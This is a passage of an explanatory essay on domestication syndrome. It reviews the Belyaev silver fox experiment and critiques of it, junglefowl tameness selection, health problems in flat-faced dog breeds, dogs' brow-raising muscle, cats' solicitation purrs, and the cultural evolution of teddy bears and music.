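Domestic mammals often differ from their wild relatives in similar ways. White patches, drooping ears and longer breeding seasons appear in several species, even though people kept horses for transport, cattle for food and dogs for protection. Charles Darwin catalogued such traits in 1868, and biologists now call the set the domestication syndrome. It would be an odd coincidence if breeders had wanted each of these traits in so many different animals. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev suspected that breeders had always needed tame animals, with little fear of people and little aggression toward them, and that the other traits were side effects of selecting for tameness.

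### The fox experiment

Belyaev began to test this idea in 1959 at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, with the biologist Lyudmila Trut as lead researcher. They started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, from Soviet fur farms. A researcher put a gloved hand into each fox's cage and scored the animal's reaction. Most of the founders were aggressive, fearful or both, according to *Human Social Evolution*, but a few explored the glove. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that the team tested hundreds of foxes in each generation and bred from the tamest 10%, choosing them only by their tameness score. The researchers also kept an unselected line for comparison and bred another line for aggression.

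Within six generations, some foxes in the tame line licked the researchers' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when they left. In 1969 a fox called Mechta became the first with floppy ears. By the fifteenth generation, the tame foxes had about half the stress-hormone level of wild foxes. Dugatkin also lists smaller adrenal glands, more serotonin, mottled coats, shorter snouts, longer breeding seasons and an ability to follow a person's gaze as well as dogs do.

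Some of these changes are hardly separate from tameness. A fox that whines for attention is showing tameness, and a weaker stress response may be part of what makes it tame. The changes in ears, tails and coats are harder to explain because they have no obvious connection with how a fox reacts to a human hand.

### The neural crest hypothesis

Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had altered the foxes' hormones, with effects throughout the body. In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a more specific mechanism, which begins in the embryo. Early on, a sheet of tissue folds into a tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Cells along the crests of the fold, called neural crest cells, break away and travel through the body. Different ones become pigment cells in the skin, build the bone and cartilage of the face, and contribute to the teeth. Neural crest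 cells also form much of the nervous system outside the brain and spinal cord, and the inner part of the adrenal gland (the adrenal medulla), which releases adrenaline.

Suppose some animals inherit gene variants that leave them with slightly fewer neural crest cells, or with cells that travel less well. Their adrenal glands develop less fully, so they react less strongly to a threat, and a breeder who selects only for temperament chooses them. But the same shortage affects every other place the cells were due to reach. Patches of skin without pigment cells grow white hair, weak cartilage lets the ears droop, and the jaws and teeth are smaller.

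The hypothesis depends on pleiotropy, because it needs gene variants that change tameness and coat or ears together. Evidence for such variants is sparse. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, point out that a gene can have many functions while a particular variant of it alters only one trait. Supporters of the hypothesis cite genome scans that found signs of past selection near neural crest genes in domestic animals. However, the scans contain no information about the animals' traits, and the genes have other functions. In rabbits, one of the cited genes is *SOX2*, which also keeps embryonic stem cells unspecialised and helps maintain the cells that will become the brain. Selection near *SOX2* could have acted on any of these functions.

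Breeding experiments can check more directly whether traits share a genetic cause. When geneticists crossed wild-type and domestic chickens, several domestic traits at first seemed to map to the same places in the genome. After more generations of crossing, these places turned out to contain separate genes lying close together. Further breeding can separate traits linked in this way, but not two effects of a single variant. Wilkins and colleagues have also said that their hypothesis would be refuted if embryos of domestic animals had as many neural crest cells as those of their wild relatives.

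### The foxes' Canadian past

The fox results are worth explaining only if selection for tameness caused them. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the Russian foxes to Prince Edward Island, Canada. Fur traders had long failed to breed foxes in captivity, because most would not mate and the females often ate their young. In the 1880s Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton succeeded by giving them large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. Dalton bred for jet-black coats and Oulton for white bars on the outer hairs. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. A 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his farm foxes in his arms.

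Mitochondrial DNA from 24 foxes in the experiment was entirely of Canadian origin. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Johnson, Bastounes and colleagues, 2024), which Trut co-wrote, also places the start of captive breeding in Atlantic Canada, though it dates the first record to 1896. Belyaev's founding foxes therefore came from a population that people had bred for decades, and he favoured the calmest. The Canadian foxes already included friendly animals, animals with white patches and a few whose ears flopped in adulthood.

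Lord and colleagues would attribute a trait to selection for tameness only if it appeared or quickly became more common when the selection began, was significantly more common in the selected population than in the unselected one, and was more likely to occur in tamer individuals within the selected population. They found no trait that met all three criteria, either in the foxes or in seven other well-studied species.

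| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line | Earlier record in Canadian farm foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | None found |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Delayed ear raising | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Floppy ears are the fox experiment's most famous side trait, but they are rare. The trait, called "delayed ear raising", means that a pup's ears were still floppy after three weeks, though they might stand up later. Its frequency differed between the lines by six foxes in 10,000. Lord and colleagues found only anecdotes about shorter snouts, and skull measurements did not distinguish the tame foxes from the others. The tame foxes' brains were no smaller either.

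White patches and curled tails show much larger differences, but selection for tameness is not the only possible cause. The foxes had passed through at least three bottlenecks: the founding of the Canadian farms, the shipment to Russia and Belyaev's choice of founders. In small populations, gene variants become common or rare by chance, a process called genetic drift. If a variant starts at frequency p, the variance of its frequency after t generations of drift is

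p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/2N)ᵗ]

where N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. For example, suppose a variant starts at 10% and N is 50. After 30 generations, the standard deviation of its frequency is about 15 percentage points. Two such lines could easily end up as far apart as the tame and unselected foxes did, without any link between coat and temperament. Several tame lines, bred separately, would have guarded against this, because drift would rarely push them all in the same direction.

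The researchers may also have selected for some of these traits directly. Belyaev designed the experiment to find Darwin's traits, and the people scoring the foxes could see which animals had them. Lord and colleagues suggest that this could have biased the scores and the choice of parents without anyone noticing. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may just be how a friendly fox greets people.

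Lord and colleagues found no data on whether most of the fox traits were associated with tameness, so their critique leaves the question open. An association would also be hard to detect once nearly every fox in the line was tame. And a trait can spread as a side effect of selection for tameness even if the founders already had it, since selection mostly works on existing variation. The Canadian history disproves the popular story that wild foxes developed entirely new dog-like features, but it doesn't show that selection for tameness played no part in spreading the patches.

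There is better evidence for earlier breeding. The tame foxes matured about a month sooner than the unselected ones, and 16% had a longer breeding season, although no pups survived from matings outside the normal season. Chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity, and the unselected foxes had higher stress hormone levels. An early study from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier and that a fox that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. This links the two traits within individual animals and suggests that foxes simply breed more readily in a cage when they are less afraid of their keepers. If so, a wild fox with the same genes might not breed any earlier.

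### Is there a syndrome to explain?

Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, defended the syndrome. Ben Gleeson and Laura Wilson, in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, summarise the defence as arguing that signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot be evidence that it doesn't exist. This is right, since one would expect farm foxes to have white patches if domestication produces them. But Gleeson and Wilson add that these traits appeared before Belyaev began selecting for tameness, which weakens the claim that his selection set them off.

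Dominic Wright and colleagues objected to Lord and colleagues' definition, which counted a trait as part of the syndrome only if it spread because of a genetic connection with tameness. Under that definition, anyone who doubted the connection also had to doubt the syndrome. Wright and colleagues defended the syndrome by defining it instead as a set of visible changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour that almost all domestic animals share, whatever the cause. Johnsson and colleagues, a group that includes Wright, exclude several of the traits that made the foxes famous (floppy ears, tail shape and facial shape) because they are not universal.

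In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered that even this shorter list lacks good evidence, because many studies compare domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. Researchers had compared horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. They had compared sheep with a wild species that split from the closest wild relative of domestic sheep more than a million years ago. Giant dog breeds have small brains for their body size, but average-sized dogs do not differ significantly from modern wolves in relative brain size. Tameness is the only trait that all domestic animals share, and Lord and colleagues consider that true by definition.

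Gleeson and Wilson accept that the syndrome exists, in a variable form, but attribute it to changes in which animals reproduce. In their account, when people control mating, females have less choice among males, and males gain less from fighting one another. Selection on males' weapons therefore relaxes, and horns or teeth may shrink in species whose males fight with them. Food also becomes more reliable and predators rarer. Captivity puts mothers under stress, which creates new selection for those that cope with it, because they leave more young. Neural crest cells contribute to many of the syndrome's features, so tissues that come from them would often change even if no gene linked ears to temperament.

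King and Donaldson kept a colony of Norway rats for 25 generations. Only six of the 20 wild-caught females bred, and nearly all of these failed to suckle their young, so albino laboratory rats fostered some of the litters. The experimenters did not try to tame the rats or select tame ones, but later generations lost their fear of people and became more fertile than wild rats. Hooded, piebald and albino coats also appeared, as did short tails with missing vertebrae.

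The rats show that a domestic-looking population can arise without anybody choosing tame parents. Tameness may still have mattered, because calm rats probably bred best in cages, and the colony did become tamer. Inbreeding is another possible explanation, since a colony that starts with six breeding females will soon show recessive coat colours that are usually hidden in wild rats. The fox line bred for aggression is harder to reconcile with Belyaev's theory. According to Gleeson and Wilson, domestication traits appeared there too, which makes sense if cages and farm ancestry caused them but not if tameness did. They concede that their hypothesis, which involves several causes, is harder to test than one with a single cause.

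### How much of domestication was selection by approval?

Both the rats and the Canadian foxes changed partly because some animals coped with captivity better than others, which is not selection by approval. Belyaev saw the same kind of selection in river otters. Few of them bred in captivity, and he gave up the experiment. Herders who killed dangerous bulls or boars did select by approval. They made their herds tamer over time even if they didn't mean to, an example of what Darwin called unconscious selection.

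In many species, domestication may have begun before people controlled the animals. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) defines domestication as evolution in response to an environment that people have created, and a domestic population as one that can no longer sustain itself outside such an environment. Its examples include dogs and also house sparrows, which few people would call domestic. The definition does not depend on who controlled whom or whether anyone intended the result.

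An animal that tolerates people can eat their scraps and will leave more young, whether or not people like it. Red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, came to live near people because dry rice farming attracted them, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. Between 76% and 83% of dogs today live outside direct human control. Some of the strongest genetic signs of selection that distinguish dogs from wolves involve starch digestion, presumably an adaptation to human food.

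Nobody knows how much of early domestication was selection by approval, and it probably varied by species. The traits shared by ancient domestic animals are therefore weak evidence about what human approval produces. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people demonstrably chose the parents for tameness alone.

### Selecting junglefowl for calmness

Per Jensen's group at Linköping University in Sweden has run such an experiment with red junglefowl. The researchers interbred birds from two zoo populations for two generations to mix their genes. They then bred the least fearful birds together and the most fearful birds together, and kept an unselected line by mating intermediate birds at random. At 12 weeks, each bird stood alone in a three-metre-long arena while a person approached in stages and then tried to touch it. The researchers scored its fear from 1, for a bird that calmly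 explored, to 5, for one that froze or tried to escape. Birds from all the lines shared the same pens.

This design improves on the fox experiment because the researchers measured the founding generation before selection began, so they can tell whether a difference arose in the tame line, the fearful line or both. However, the birds were imperfect stand-ins for wild ancestors because the zoo stock probably carries some domestic chicken ancestry (Agnvall and Jensen, 2016, *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour*). Each line also had only about 30 to 40 birds per generation, so some differences between the lines may be due to genetic drift.

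After five generations, the average fear score was 2.5 in the tame line, 3.2 in the unselected line and 3.6 in the fearful line. Agnvall and Jensen then tested behaviour less related to people. The lines differed in how often they stood alert after a model hawk passed overhead, which suggests that fear of people is partly a general wariness of predators. They did not differ in how they foraged, or in how long they lay still after someone turned them on their backs. Agnvall and Jensen had expected more differences, because an earlier study of the same population had found high genetic correlations between fear of humans and several of these behaviours. Breeders use such correlations to predict how selection for one trait will change another, but here they were a poor guide to the effects of five generations of selection.

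Body weight changed more clearly. Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017), in *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, found that by the fifth generation the tame birds were heavier than the founding generation had been and the fearful birds were lighter. A correlated response should move the two lines in opposite directions like this. But only one line was bred each way, so drift could also have produced the result. If drift had shifted both lines, there would be a one-in-four chance that it made the tame line heavier and the fearful line lighter. The tame birds were still heavier in the tenth generation, but they descended from the same lines, so this isn't an independent test.

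Crossing the lines guards better against chance results. In *Tameness correlates with domestication related traits in a Red Junglefowl intercross*, Katajamaa and Jensen (2020) took four birds from each line after eight generations of selection and mated tame birds with fearful ones. They then let the descendants breed at random for two more generations, with each generation reshuffling the genes of the two lines. If the tame line had become heavy by chance, through genes on different chromosomes from those that affect fear, calmness and weight would no longer have been linked. But among 113 birds in the third generation of the cross, the calmer ones were still heavier when young, at 46 and 112 days. By 200 days the difference had disappeared, partly because the more fearful hens caught up.

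The cross therefore supports faster early growth as a correlated response, though not strongly. Katajamaa and Jensen describe the correlations as relatively weak, and they tested so many traits that a few would probably have reached statistical significance by chance. The cross also can't distinguish pleiotropy from linkage, because three generations leave long stretches of chromosome intact. Calmness might also increase growth without any special growth gene, since birds that spend less time watching their keepers have more time to eat. *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size* (Gjøen, Cunha and Jensen, 2023) notes that the tame birds are more inclined to feed and gain more weight per gram of food.

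### The shrinking brain

Reports of smaller brains in the tame junglefowl have attracted attention because reduced brain size is a core trait of the supposed syndrome. The group has weighed the brains of three sets of birds from the selected lines.

| Birds | Brain weight, tame line compared with fearful line | Brain as a share of body weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, fifth generation | Lighter | Smaller |
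| Five-week-old chicks, tenth generation | Heavier | Smaller |
| Adults, tenth generation | No significant difference | Smaller |

The tame birds also had heavier bodies, which could help explain why the right-hand column looks consistent. Among animals of the same kind, a heavier animal usually has a heavier brain, but the brain makes up a smaller share of its body weight. For example, if brain weight rose with the square root of body weight, a bird that was 20% heavier would have a brain about 10% heavier, and its brain's share of body weight would fall by about 9% because of body size alone.

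*Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition* (Katajamaa and Jensen, 2020) tested this possibility in 36 chicks from the tenth generation. The difference in brain size between the lines disappeared after adjustment for body weight (p = 0.92). Gjøen and colleagues reported only the ratio for their 31 adults, without this adjustment, so body weight may also explain their result.

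In the fifth generation, the fearful birds had heavier brains than the tame birds but lighter bodies, so body weight cannot explain the difference in brain weight. Since the founding generation, the fearful birds' brains had become heavier, while the tame birds' brains had not become significantly lighter. The title of the paper by Agnvall and colleagues attributes a reduction in brain size to selection for tameness, but their measurements fit better with selection for fear having increased it. The difference between the two lines did not appear in later birds.

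Results for the parts of the brain are also inconsistent. The cerebrum made up a smaller share of the brain in the tame line after five generations, but a larger share in the calmer hens of the intercross. The cerebellum, which helps control movement and may also affect fear learning, was relatively large in both sets of tame adults but not in the chicks. In the intercross, its size was unrelated to the birds' fear of humans, although Gjøen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that crossed birds with a larger cerebellum came to react less to a frightening but harmless stimulus.

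### White patches in rats and dogs

Belyaev also started tame and aggressive lines of rats. *The domestication of the larynx* treats the tame rats as a successful repetition of the fox experiment, with changes in behaviour, physiology and neurochemistry that were not selected for. Lord and colleagues add that the founders were rats living close to people, and that behaviour changed significantly within 13 generations. Geneticists later crossed the two lines and mapped the genes involved, which makes it possible to test whether white patches and tameness are inherited together. White spotting was not inherited with tameness, and Johnsson and colleagues report that the domestication traits in general were only weakly linked in this cross. That counts against the neural crest account of white patches, at least in rats. As of 2019, nobody had examined the question in the gene-mapping studies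 of the foxes.

Platzer, Gunter and Feuerbacher (2023), in *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs*, looked for a related pattern in 208 American shelter dogs by comparing their coats with levels of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine, both in the shelter and around outings or stays with people. Neither coat colour nor the extent of white spotting predicted cortisol levels. This is only an indirect test, because cortisol comes from the outer part of the adrenal gland, which neural crest cells do not form, and because people have often chosen dogs for their coats.

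### Which side traits have good support

The best-supported side effects of selection for tameness are a weaker stress response and, in captive foxes, earlier breeding. Reduced fear could plausibly explain both, and the link between fear and breeding also appeared among individual foxes. Faster early growth has the next-best support. In junglefowl, early growth changed with selection in both directions, and its association with tameness remained after a cross between the lines reshuffled their genes, but this evidence comes from a single pair of lines.

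Breeding for tameness may produce white patches in foxes, where they were twelve times as common in the tame line as in the unselected one. But drift could explain that difference, and the rat cross showed no shared inheritance of tameness and white patches. Curled tails may be a sign of a fox's mood. The experiments give no good reason to believe that breeding for tameness produces floppy ears, shorter faces or smaller brains. The side traits with good evidence are mostly ones we would expect in a calmer animal's body, and the evidence is weakest for the changes in appearance that made the fox experiment famous.

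## What people select when they choose pets

People choosing a pet have no standard test like the one researchers used in the tameness experiments, where they bred from the best scorers. Most would say they want a healthy, good-tempered animal, but they may decide after seeing a photograph, spending a few minutes at a kennel or meeting a friend's dog. Breeders produce more of whatever sells. According to *Prevailing Clusters of Canine Behavioural Traits in Historical US Demand*, dog breeders shifted their emphasis from function to fashion in the mid-nineteenth century, when kennel clubs emerged.

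### Flat-faced dogs

Pugs, bulldogs and French Bulldogs have baby-like faces, with short muzzles, broad skulls and prominent eyes. *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* (Waller, Peirce and colleagues, 2013) cites experiments in which people preferred dogs and cats with infant-like faces. Buyers pay well for this look. In the UK, a French Bulldog puppy could sell for up to £1,570, according to *Acquiring a Pet Dog*, a review of how people choose dogs.

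Breeding has shortened the skulls of flat-faced dogs without shrinking the soft tissue inside to match. The soft palate and tongue crowd the throat, folds of tissue fill the nose, and the nostrils may be little more than slits. The dog has to suck harder to draw in air, which can make the tissues swell and narrow the airway further. Vets call this brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome. Affected dogs snore, tire quickly and sleep badly, and they overheat easily because dogs cool themselves by panting.

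Buyers select directly for the flat face. The breathing disease is a correlated response, since hardly anyone sets out to buy a dog that struggles for air. It can build up quickly. If breeders keep the flattest-faced tenth of each generation, the selection intensity is 1.755. If flatness and airway obstruction each have a heritability of 0.4, and their genetic correlation is 0.5, average obstruction rises by 1.755 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35 standard deviations per generation, or about one standard deviation in three generations. Because the correlation is below 1, some flat-faced dogs breathe better than others, so breeders could slow or reverse the trend by testing dogs' breathing before mating them, though accepting longer muzzles would help more.

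Many owners of flat-faced dogs would still choose the same breed again. They judge the whole animal, and a dog with a poor airway can be affectionate, funny and content in a small flat. Someone who has only ever known pugs may think snorting is normal, or find it endearing. Beliefs about a breed's behaviour can also affect its popularity, which *Prevailing Clusters* illustrates with a Danish study of people who own French Bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles Spaniels.

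An owner who wants another French Bulldog after ten years with the first is making something close to a considered judgement. But the owner may have misread the dog's symptoms, and the dog suffers most of the harm. Asking buyers to think for longer may therefore do little to help these breeds, unless buyers also learn to recognise laboured breathing.

### Breed fashions

*Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* (Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues, 2013) found no significant relationship between a dog breed's popularity and its behaviour or lifespan. If buyers put health and temperament first, healthier and better-behaved breeds ought to be more popular. The study used the American Kennel Club's registrations of more than 50 million dogs between 1926 and 2005, and a behaviour questionnaire that owners had completed about 8,645 dogs from 80 breeds. The questionnaire covered 14 traits, such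 as trainability, fear of strangers and aggression towards the owner. Comparing these traits with four measures of popularity, including total registrations and how fast a breed rose and fell in popularity, gave 56 correlations. Only two were statistically significant before correction for multiple testing, about as many as chance would produce, and none were afterwards.

More popular breeds had more inherited disorders. This doesn't necessarily mean that buyers prefer traits that cause disease. Researchers may look harder for disorders in common breeds, and breeders rushing to meet demand may overuse a few popular sires and spread their harmful mutations. Ghirlanda and colleagues also counted the disorders known in each breed, which is a poor measure of how many dogs have them or how badly they suffer.

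People often choose a dog breed because others have chosen it. Registrations of Irish setters rose from about 2,500 in 1961 to over 60,000 in 1974, then fell to about 3,000 by 1986, though the dogs themselves can hardly have changed that much. *Acquiring a Pet Dog* reports that in breeds with this boom-and-bust pattern, the boom lasted about 14 years on average. When buyers copy one another, all the popular breed's typical traits become more common among dogs, including diseases and habits that played no part in buyers' choices. Breeds with more disorders lost popularity between 1996 and 2005, which suggests some correction, but the number of disorders explained only about 10% of the variation in how breeds' popularity changed.

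These figures compare whole breeds, so they don't show what a family looks for when choosing a puppy within a breed.

### Puppy-dog eyes

In a shelter, people choose between individual dogs. Waller and colleagues visited four British shelters and filmed bull breeds, such as Staffordshire bull terriers and mastiffs, for two minutes each while an experimenter stood at the kennel with one hand held out. They counted how often each dog raised its inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look larger, and noted how long it waited for a home. They excluded two dogs with unusually long stays, leaving 27. Dogs that raised their brows more found homes sooner, and the best-fitting curve was

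days in shelter = 114 × (number of brow raises)^(−0.515)

This predicts a stay of about 50 days for a dog that raised its brows five times and 35 days for one that raised them ten times. Each doubling in the number of brow raises shortens the predicted stay by 30%.

Dogs that wagged their tails for longer also waited longer to be adopted, which is unexpected if adopters were looking for friendliness. But with so few dogs and a dozen traits to test, neither this correlation nor the one with brow movement would remain statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The dogs were also reacting to an experimenter, and nobody recorded how they behaved towards the people who adopted them. Even if adopters did respond to the brow movement, it is unclear why, because it looks infant-like, resembles human sadness and exposes more of the white of the eye.

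*Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (Kaminski, Waller and colleagues, 2019) proposed that this human preference had changed dogs' anatomy. The team dissected the heads of six dogs and four grey wolves and found differences only around the eyes. Dogs generally had a distinct muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, the levator anguli oculi medialis, while wolves had only scant fibres or a small tendon. The abstract describes the muscle as uniformly present in dogs, but according to a note to the results, the team couldn't find it in the Siberian husky. The team also analysed films of 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves, each facing a stranger for about two minutes. The dogs raised their brows a median of 10 times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements.

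If the muscle evolved because people liked its effect, wild species should lack it. In 2024 a team led by the anatomist Heather Smith dissected one African wild dog, from Phoenix Zoo, and found the muscle to be similar in size to that of domestic dogs (Scientific American, *Puppy-Dog Eyes in Wild Canines Spark Rethink on Dog Evolution*). *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too* (Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-developed muscle in coyotes, based on ten dissections. Genetic tests on four of the coyotes showed no significant dog ancestry that could explain it. *Beyond Domestication* (De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports the muscle in all 12 animals dissected from four South American species, whose lineage separated from that of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. The muscle may not be universal, since *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology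 in Canids* records it in three coyotes but not in five foxes.

The simplest explanation is that an early ancestor had the muscle and grey wolves largely lost it. Otherwise, several lineages must have evolved it separately. Anne Burrows, a co-author of the 2019 study, now wonders whether wolves changed, rather than dogs. Human preference may still have helped dogs keep the muscle or use it more. De Souza-Junior and colleagues cite evidence that dogs' facial muscles have more fast-twitch fibres than wolves', which suits quick expressions. But these fibres also suit barking, so they don't show that people selected for expressive faces.

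Dogs may not raise their brows to communicate. In *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021) trained 21 dogs, nearly all Labradors, to wait at a window for food or a toy. Either a person sitting behind the window or a machine delivered the reward. The dogs raised their brows more often with the machine, and only 6% of brow raises occurred without an eye movement. Every dog met the machine first, so the order may have affected the result. However, an earlier experiment had found that dogs raised their brows more when a person faced them than when she turned away.

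A movement that only accompanies a glance can help a dog get adopted if adopters like it, even if the dog doesn't make it for that purpose. But a quick adoption affects later generations only if the dog breeds, and shelters commonly neuter the dogs they rehome. Breeding for looks may also have made dogs' faces harder to read. In *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions*, Hobkirk and Twiss (2024) predicted wolves' emotional states from their facial movements more reliably than those of rescue dogs. They attribute the difference to the altered shape of dogs' faces.

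### Inherited appeals and learned ones

Dogs may greet people differently from wolves partly because people treat them differently. *Differences in dogs' and wolves' human-directed greeting behaviour* (Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 dogs and 11 wolves that staff at an Austrian research centre had raised by hand in the same way. When a familiar person greeted them through a fence, the dogs raised their brows for longer than the wolves did. But the people also smiled for longer at the dogs and made more intense expressions. The dogs may have learned from years of warmer treatment, or the people may have been responding to friendlier animals. The study couldn't separate these explanations.

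Cats provide a stronger case for learning. In 2009, *The cry embedded within the purr*, by McComb, Taylor and colleagues, compared recordings of ten cats purring while seeking food and in other situations. Fifty people heard the recordings at equal volume and judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. These purrs contained a high-pitched component at about 380 Hz, which National Geographic's *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr* compares to the frequency of a baby's cry. Removing this component made the purrs sound less urgent but, according to Why Evolution Is True's *A cat’s “solicitation purr” contains a cry* (2015), no more pleasant.

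An owner may therefore feed a cat just to make the purring stop. Feeding the cat still reinforces the purr, so people can encourage a behaviour without approving of it. The experiment measured how people judged the sounds, but didn't test whether the cry gets cats fed sooner.

Not all cats purr this way. McComb says in the University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation* that the habit seems to develop mostly in cats that live one-to-one with their owners, while meowing is more common in large, busy households. This suggests a cat learns which sound brings food in its own home. *The Contextual Cat* describes the same process for meows, in which cats try different meows and each cat and owner develop their own form of communication. Raising kittens by hand, away from their mothers, would help show how much of the purr is inherited.

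If the cry is learned, it can become common among pet cats without genetic change, because each new cat learns it from its owner's responses. Owners often have little influence on the genes of the next generation, since their cats are neutered. In *Association between androgen receptor gene and behavioral traits in cats (Felis catus)* (Okamoto, Hattori and Inoue-Murayama, 2025), owners in Japan described 441 pet cats, of which 430 had been neutered.

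Cats may still inherit a tendency to call. Okamoto and colleagues examined a hormone receptor gene in 280 mixed-breed cats and found that owners gave higher purring scores to cats with shorter versions of it. The researchers tested 23 kinds of behaviour in each sex, so they could expect about two significant results by chance. They found four, including one for purring in each sex. The questionnaire covered purring in general, so the result doesn't show that cats inherit the cry.

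Meows have also changed since domestication. *The Contextual Cat* cites a study in which domestic cats' meows were more pleasant than those of wildcats, and infers that cats with pleasing meows survived better. Russo, Schild and Knörnschild (2025), in *Meows encode less individual information than purrs*, found that domestic cats' meows varied more than those of five wild species. But they had only six meows from three African wildcats, the species domestic cats descend from. They also recorded the domestic cats in homes and shelters as the animals waited for food or attention, so some of the extra variety could be learned.

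### Working ability when nobody tests it

Some breeds, such as Border Collies and Labradors, have separate show and working lines. Breeders of working lines choose parents that herd or retrieve well, while show breeders look mainly for dogs that match the breed standard. If show breeders ignore working ability, selection for it weakens.

When selection for a behaviour weakens, the behaviour declines slowly, so any loss may be hard to see after only about 150 years of kennel clubs, or roughly 40 generations of dogs. *The Welfare of Dogs as an Aspect of the Human–Dog Bond* reports mixed evidence on whether modern breeds have kept the inherited behaviours that once suited them to their work. It adds that in Western, industrialised societies, often only a minority of a breed's enthusiasts still breed and train dogs for its original work.

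A clear difference between show and working lines could have causes other than relaxed selection. Pet owners may dislike a dog that chases bicycles or rounds up children, and breeders who avoid such dogs are selecting against working behaviour. A show line may also descend from a few successful dogs that happened to be poor workers, and working puppies usually get more training. To compare the lines fairly, researchers would need to raise puppies from both in the same way and give them the same tests, in several breeds. A steep decline in working behaviour in most of the show lines would point to active selection against it.

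Okamoto and colleagues suggest a similar process in cats. The longer versions of the receptor gene, which are associated with less purring, are more common in pedigree cats than in mixed breeds. Most of the mixed-breed cats in their study were rescued strays, which may once have needed to call to people to survive, whereas breeders feed pedigree kittens whether they call or not. This explanation is speculative and based on a single gene, and chance in small breeding populations could also explain the pattern.

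### Companionship as a function

One reply to all this is that companionship is itself a function, and the one people now select for. A Labrador that has never retrieved a bird can still do its job if its owners wanted a friend for their children. The idea is old. According to *The Contextual Cat*, Old Irish law counted purring among a cat's attractions, and a cat that couldn't catch vermin was still worth half the full price.

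The reply is convincing about lost working ability but less so about how people choose. If people chose dogs for companionship, breeds that were easier to live with should have been more popular, but Ghirlanda and colleagues found no sign of this. If anything, popular breeds tended to be less trainable and more aggressive towards their owners, though these correlations weren't significant. Perhaps companionship depends on qualities the questionnaire missed, such as the pleasure of looking at a particular face, in which case people who buy pugs for their faces are getting the companion they wanted.

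The dog still struggles to breathe, even if its owner is pleased with it. Laboured breathing also makes it a worse companion by most owners' standards, because it means shorter walks, broken sleep and bills for surgery. Breeders could reduce the problem and still produce affectionate dogs, but they would probably have to breed for less flat faces, and buyers would have to keep wanting the dogs.

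## Which stories, songs and headlines audiences keep alive

People who retell a story can change it, unlike people who buy a pug, who get the genes its breeder chose. A storyteller may drop a dull detail, exaggerate the ending or fill a gap in memory with something that fits. Audiences still select stories by repeating some and forgetting others. People who make songs, toys and headlines can also see what succeeds and supply more of it.

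Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, argue that the changes people make when copying limit how far cultural evolution can be compared with genetics. Genetic changes are mostly rare and undirected, whereas people make many changes when they copy and tend to make the same kinds. In experiments by Kirby and others, volunteers learned artificial languages from one another, and the languages acquired basic properties of real ones although nobody had selected among them. In the Price equation, the transmission term accounted for all of the change, as it did in Nettle's simulation where singers picked their teachers at random.

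Makers also change things deliberately. *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear* (Hinde and Barden, 1985) measured only 15 bears, made since 1903 and shown at a UK exhibition, and found that their faces had become more like babies', with larger foreheads and shorter snouts. *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?* (Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues, 2025) measured 250 bears from eight manufacturers and confirmed only part of the trend. Between the 1900s and the 1980s, foreheads grew until the eyes sat below the middle of the face, but the eyes got no bigger and the heads no rounder. The correlation between forehead height and date was 0.25, compared with 0.59 in the 1985 sample.

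It isn't clear who did the selecting. Adults usually buy teddy bears for small children, and Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995) asked in *The survival of the cutest* whether the adults or the children were responsible for the change. Designers may have anticipated what both groups would like. Hinde and Barden thought the makers were "cognizant of the selective forces", and Borredon and colleagues mention that Disney's designers considered forehead height very important. A designer who knows what buyers like can redraw a face without waiting for the plainer bears to go unsold.

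### Music without composers

In DarwinTunes, the experiment without human makers, a program kept a population of 100 eight-second loops, all descended from two that a computer had generated at random. Listeners rated the loops from one to five in batches of 20. The program discarded the ten least popular, paired the rest at random and mixed each pair's features to make new loops, with some random mutation. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues ran this for 2,513 generations with 6,931 listeners (*Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, 2012). According to Inside Science, the listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops, fewer than two per loop on average, so a loop's survival depended heavily on who happened to hear it.

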